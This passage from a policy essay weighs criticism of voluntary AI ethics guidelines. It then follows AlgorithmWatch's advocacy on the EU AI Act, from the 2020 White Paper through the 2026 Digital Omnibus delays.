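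Munn's further claim, that principles are a "dangerous distraction", is harder to support. He assumes that money and effort spent on principles are taken from better approaches, such as auditing systems or confronting wider structures of oppression. This may be true of some companies, but the same people can write principles and then press for audits, as the EU's expert group did when it followed its ethics guidelines with recommendations for regulation.

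Defenders of guidelines reply that Munn faults them for lacking consequences, when their job is to set out what developers should do. Laws, technical standards or certification schemes can supply the consequences. They point to the EU's CE mark, which manufacturers of many products put on the products themselves to declare that they meet European safety requirements. They also say that Munn's proposals are already common in guidelines. Transparency, for example, appeared in 73 of the 84 documents that Anna Jobin and colleagues surveyed in 2019. They add that a guideline can deal with a contested term such as fairness by requiring developers to choose a definition, explain the choice and make it public.

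The last reply is a good answer to the charge of meaninglessness, since a developer can follow such a requirement without settling what fairness is. The other replies are less effective against the charge of toothlessness. The CE mark is effective because the law requires it and authorities can take unsafe products off the market, so the comparison supports the case for binding rules. A guideline can also call for audits without ensuring that anyone carries them out.

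Morley and colleagues offer a similar defence. They compare ethical principles to a constitution, which nobody faults for failing to regulate medical appliances in detail. But a constitution usually has courts and ordinary legislation behind it. Morley and colleagues accept that principles are not enough, and find that most tools for applying them are either too flexible, which leaves room for ethics washing, or too strict to suit different contexts. They propose combining principles and tools with regular ethical reviews and an independent board with access to a company's data and code. Several of them had a professional interest in this approach. Three had worked for Digital Catapult, a British organisation that offers ethics consultations to AI start-ups, and another chaired its ethics board.

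Delacroix and Wagner instead want professional bodies in computing to set ethical standards and punish members who break them. Their model is British healthcare, where professional ethics and law have developed together. Their test case is Bill 29, a proposal made in Quebec in June 2019 to bring much of computing under the province's licensing rules for engineers. Quebec already had disciplinary councils for its professions, with procedures set by law. A coalition that included Microsoft and the AI company Element AI lobbied against the licence and proposed certification for "critical software" instead.

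Delacroix and Wagner agree that the bill was too broad, because it could have covered almost any computer system. They suggest starting with a few high-risk uses, such as technology for political campaigns, and extending the requirement gradually. The coalition's opposition is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, although it shows a company with published AI principles resisting a rule backed by penalties.

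In 2021 Paul de Laat, whom AlgorithmWatch thanks as a contributor to the inventory, used material that companies had published about their own work to answer the charge of ethics washing. He acknowledged that such material provides little evidence of whether the companies keep to their principles.

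## AlgorithmWatch's work for binding rules, 2019 to 2026

AlgorithmWatch was concerned with regulation before it had counted the guidelines and found them toothless. It criticised the draft of the EU's ethics guidelines before opening the inventory, and began the inventory's launch text by noting that how ADM systems "should be regulated is hotly disputed". It also published the article in which Klöver and Fanta quote Metzinger's call for rules that are "binding, enforceable and democratically fully legitimised".

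AlgorithmWatch also drew on other evidence when it argued for legislation. Its June 2020 submission to the European Commission cites *Automating Society*, its own report on automated decision-making systems in use across the EU, but not the inventory. Neither the summary of its 2021 response to the AI Act proposal nor the joint statement it helped write later that year mentions the inventory. The inventory and the advocacy for legislation both reflect a worry about promises that nobody enforces, but nothing in these documents shows that the inventory's counts influenced the law.

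### The reply to the White Paper, 2020

In February 2020 the Commission set out its ideas for AI legislation in a White Paper and invited public comment. It wanted most new obligations to apply only to high-risk systems, and one test of high risk was whether a system was used in a sector where serious risks were likely. AlgorithmWatch (2020), which called itself a "research and advocacy organisation", responded in June, two months after relaunching the inventory.

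AlgorithmWatch thought the sector test would miss dangerous systems such as VioGén, which forecasts gender-based violence in Spain, and Ghostwriter, which detects exam fraud. It proposed looking instead at how a system affects people's life chances, how many people it affects, and whether its decisions rest on mere correlations. It shared human rights groups' concern that the White Paper put global competitiveness ahead of fundamental rights.

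AlgorithmWatch's main request, made jointly with Access Now, was an EU law requiring every member state to keep a public register of the automated decision-making (ADM) systems its authorities use. Each entry would include the system's purpose, its developer and an explanation of how it works, and authorities would publish their impact assessments in the register. The two organisations also wanted independent national centres of expertise. AlgorithmWatch added requests for affordable ways for people to contest automated decisions and a legal right for researchers and journalists to obtain data.

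It also asked for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, such as using facial recognition to monitor everyone in a public place. In a draft of the White Paper, the Commission had considered banning facial recognition in public spaces for three to five years, but it had dropped the idea.

Most of these requests concern information. The centres of expertise would have had no regulatory powers, and AlgorithmWatch mentioned sanctions only in connection with data access. If its policy had grown out of counting guidelines without enforcement mechanisms, AlgorithmWatch would probably have put penalties higher on its list.

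### The AI Act proposal and the joint statement, 2021

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI, set requirements for high-risk systems and required some others to be identified as AI. AlgorithmWatch welcomed the proposal in *Draft AI Act*, a summary of its consultation response, but doubted that the Act would achieve its stated aims.

AlgorithmWatch objected to sorting systems into risk levels in advance. It wanted public bodies and companies to establish the risk case by case, through an impact assessment of every system they used. It also feared that a uniform European law would stop member states from setting stricter requirements.

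AlgorithmWatch now gave enforcement its own heading, under which it called for supervisory bodies to have clear roles, independence, enough money, and expertise in both technology and fundamental rights. It warned that risk assessment could become a "fig leaf" if companies could get around the checks, and it asked that civil society have a say in the technical standards that would fill in the law's details. It repeated its call for a biometric ban and asked that the planned EU database list all ADM systems used by public authorities, whatever their risk level.

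On 30 November 2021 AlgorithmWatch and nine other organisations published a statement they had drafted together, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*. Its dated text lists 114 signatories, while AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* lists 115. The signatories wanted everyone who uses a high-risk AI system to assess its impact on fundamental rights, publish the result and register the use. They also asked for a right to an explanation, a right to go to court, and bans on social scoring, emotion recognition, crime prediction and remote biometric identification in public.

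The joint statement called for impact assessments only for high-risk systems, a narrower demand than in AlgorithmWatch's own response. It was broader in other respects, with demands on disability access and the environmental impact of AI.

### Negotiation and verdict, 2022 to 2024

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, spent the next two years amending the proposal. AlgorithmWatch and its coalition partners asked them for accountability and redress for the people affected, limits on surveillance by police, security and migration authorities, and resistance to lobbying by large technology companies (Aszódi 2024, *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights*).

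Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023. AlgorithmWatch's press release *AI Act deal* credits the "intense advocacy efforts of civil society organizations" with securing impact assessments and public transparency duties, which it calls "key demands" of the previous three years. AlgorithmWatch was describing the success of its own campaign, and more than a hundred organisations had made similar demands, so it is hard to say how much it contributed.

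During the negotiations, lawmakers had also added rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Matthias Spielkamp, AlgorithmWatch's executive director, welcomed the fact that these were "not merely left to self-regulation". But he called the rules "rather minimal", because AlgorithmWatch had also sought protection for the click workers who label training data and accountability at every stage from developer to user. His remark about self-regulation comes closest to connecting AlgorithmWatch's view of the Act with the older dispute over voluntary principles.

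AlgorithmWatch became more critical once the full text was available. On 13 March 2024, the day Parliament voted, its *EU Parliament votes on AI Act* (2024) acknowledged "basic steps" but criticised "glaring loopholes", particularly for police and migration authorities. In April, Aszódi advised lawmakers outside the EU to learn from its mistakes. She also announced that the coalition would write a guide to help civil society groups use the law.

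### What the Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 5 bans several practices, including AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities, some forms of social scoring, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet. It also bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and using a person's profile alone to predict that they will commit a crime.

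High-risk systems are legal, but the organisations that develop or use them have duties. Some of these systems are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others serve purposes listed in an annex, in areas such as education, employment, credit, welfare, policing, migration and the courts. The companies that develop high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. *Deployers*, the organisations that use the systems, must assign competent people to supervise them, and employers must tell workers before using one on them.

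AlgorithmWatch counted an exception in Article 6(3) among the Act's major loopholes. It lets a developer decide that a system with a listed purpose is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people are not covered, but the developer makes the initial judgement about whether the exception applies.

Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the national supervisory authority. People significantly affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system can, in most cases, demand an explanation of the system's role. These rights partly provide the remedies AlgorithmWatch wanted. But the authority only has to take a complaint into account in its supervision, and the Act does not entitle the person to compensation, so anyone seeking damages has to rely on other laws.

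The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches it is €15 million or 3%. Smaller companies face the lower of the two amounts. AlgorithmWatch had rarely found anything comparable in ethics guidelines, where the issuer usually decided whether a breach had consequences. But each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, which use many of the systems that worry AlgorithmWatch most.

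### Three demands and the final text

The AI Act partly met AlgorithmWatch's demand for impact assessments. Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe whom the system will affect, what harm it could do, and how people will supervise it and handle complaints.

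That is much less than AlgorithmWatch's original demand for an assessment of every system. It also falls short of the joint statement, because most private deployers are exempt. For example, a private company that uses AI to sort job applications does not normally have to carry out this assessment, although employment is one of the Act's high-risk areas. Deployers must send their results to the supervisory authority, but the Act does not require them to publish the full assessment.

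The AI Act partly met AlgorithmWatch's demand for a public register. Developers must enter most of the listed high-risk systems in an EU database, and public authorities must register their use of them and include a summary of their impact assessment. Developers who invoke the Article 6(3) exception must also register, so the public can see that they did. But private deployers do not have to register, and the database does not cover public authorities' other ADM systems, which AlgorithmWatch had wanted included.

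The Act treats police tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a crime victim as high-risk, so the gap that AlgorithmWatch identified in 2020 has narrowed. If VioGén meets the Act's definition of AI, the Spanish authorities will have to register it. But systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a section of the register that the public cannot read, so journalists and the women VioGén assesses will not be able to see the entry.

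**Lawmakers refused a full ban on biometric mass surveillance.** The Act prohibits police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, national law must permit the use, and police normally need authorisation in advance.

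The ban does not apply to companies or to authorities acting outside law enforcement, though data protection law restricts them. It also does not cover searches of recorded footage. AlgorithmWatch complained that even a vague reference to the "threat" of an offence could justify such a search. The Act permits searches linked to a foreseeable threat, but the threat must be genuine, and police generally need authorisation to look for a particular suspect. AlgorithmWatch did not mention these conditions in its press release.

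Because member states may adopt stricter rules, AlgorithmWatch turned to national governments. On the day Parliament voted, AlgorithmWatch and 16 other organisations called on the German government to ban biometric mass surveillance without exceptions.

### The Digital Omnibus, 2025 to 2026

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them and loosen other parts of the Act, in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

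The main argument for delay was that companies lacked the technical standards they needed. These standards turn the Act's general requirements into detailed specifications, and authorities presume that a company following them complies with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by its research service, updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The bodies published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

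Companies had argued that they could not comply without clearer standards and guidance, according to a Reuters report cited by 150sec, a technology news site. The law firm Slaughter and May describes "intense lobbying" for a delay. Some support also came from outside industry. In a briefing on the proposal, the European Parliament (2026) notes that several scholars feared the Act's compliance duties could slow innovation.

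The Commission wanted to link the new start date to the availability of standards and other support. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, and produced this timetable:

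| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
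| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the listed areas, 16 months later than planned |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, a year later than planned |

This timetable still includes voluntary commitments. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations had signed a code of practice on the transparency rules. Unlike most texts in the inventory, this code helps companies meet duties that authorities can enforce.

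The delay affects two of the safeguards that AlgorithmWatch celebrated in 2023. Deployers do not have to carry out fundamental rights impact assessments until December 2027. Registration depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which also do not apply until then.

AlgorithmWatch and eight other organisations rejected the amendments in a joint analysis. *The AI Omnibus*, AlgorithmWatch's summary of the analysis, states that the Commission should have supported the existing law with guidance, resources and timely work on standards. The organisations objected that the Commission had not carried out a proper impact assessment. They also feared that the amendments would set a precedent for powerful companies to treat the period before a law applies as "a second chance to weaken rules they dislike".

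The missing standards were a real problem, though companies could legally have complied without them, at greater cost and with less certainty. They are a weaker justification for changes that have little to do with timing, such as those to the register. The Commission had proposed that developers using the Article 6(3) exception should no longer have to register. Lawmakers rejected that, which AlgorithmWatch counts as a success, but they reduced the information these developers must provide. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), justifies this reduction as a way to cut costs. Authorities can still demand a developer's full reasoning, so the change mainly limits what the public can learn.

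Lawmakers also moved AI in machinery from the Act's main rules for high-risk AI to the law on machinery. AlgorithmWatch and its partners argue that machinery law deals with physical safety and could overlook systems that set workers' pace or monitor them. However, the Commission must add comparable requirements to machinery law by August 2028, and AI intended to monitor workers' performance remains high-risk under a separate list in the Act. The organisations' concern therefore applies most to systems that manufacturers describe as tools for efficiency or quality control but that also affect how people work.

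Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warns that the delay could let some sensitive systems permanently escape oversight. The high-risk rules are not retroactive, so a developer that lawfully sells one unit of a system before they apply can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change. Postponing the rules gives developers more time to qualify for this exemption. However, the 2024 text gave systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

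Critics who found the Act too burdensome were also dissatisfied with the changes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and imposes excessive requirements on high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only given itself more time. If she is right, companies will face much the same requirements in December 2027, and some will have reason to ask for another delay.

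AlgorithmWatch and its partners are also contesting the Commission's parallel "Data Omnibus". The AI amendments already let more developers and deployers process sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity data, to detect and correct bias. The organisations fear that the Data Omnibus will create further exceptions for AI development and make the use of such data routine.
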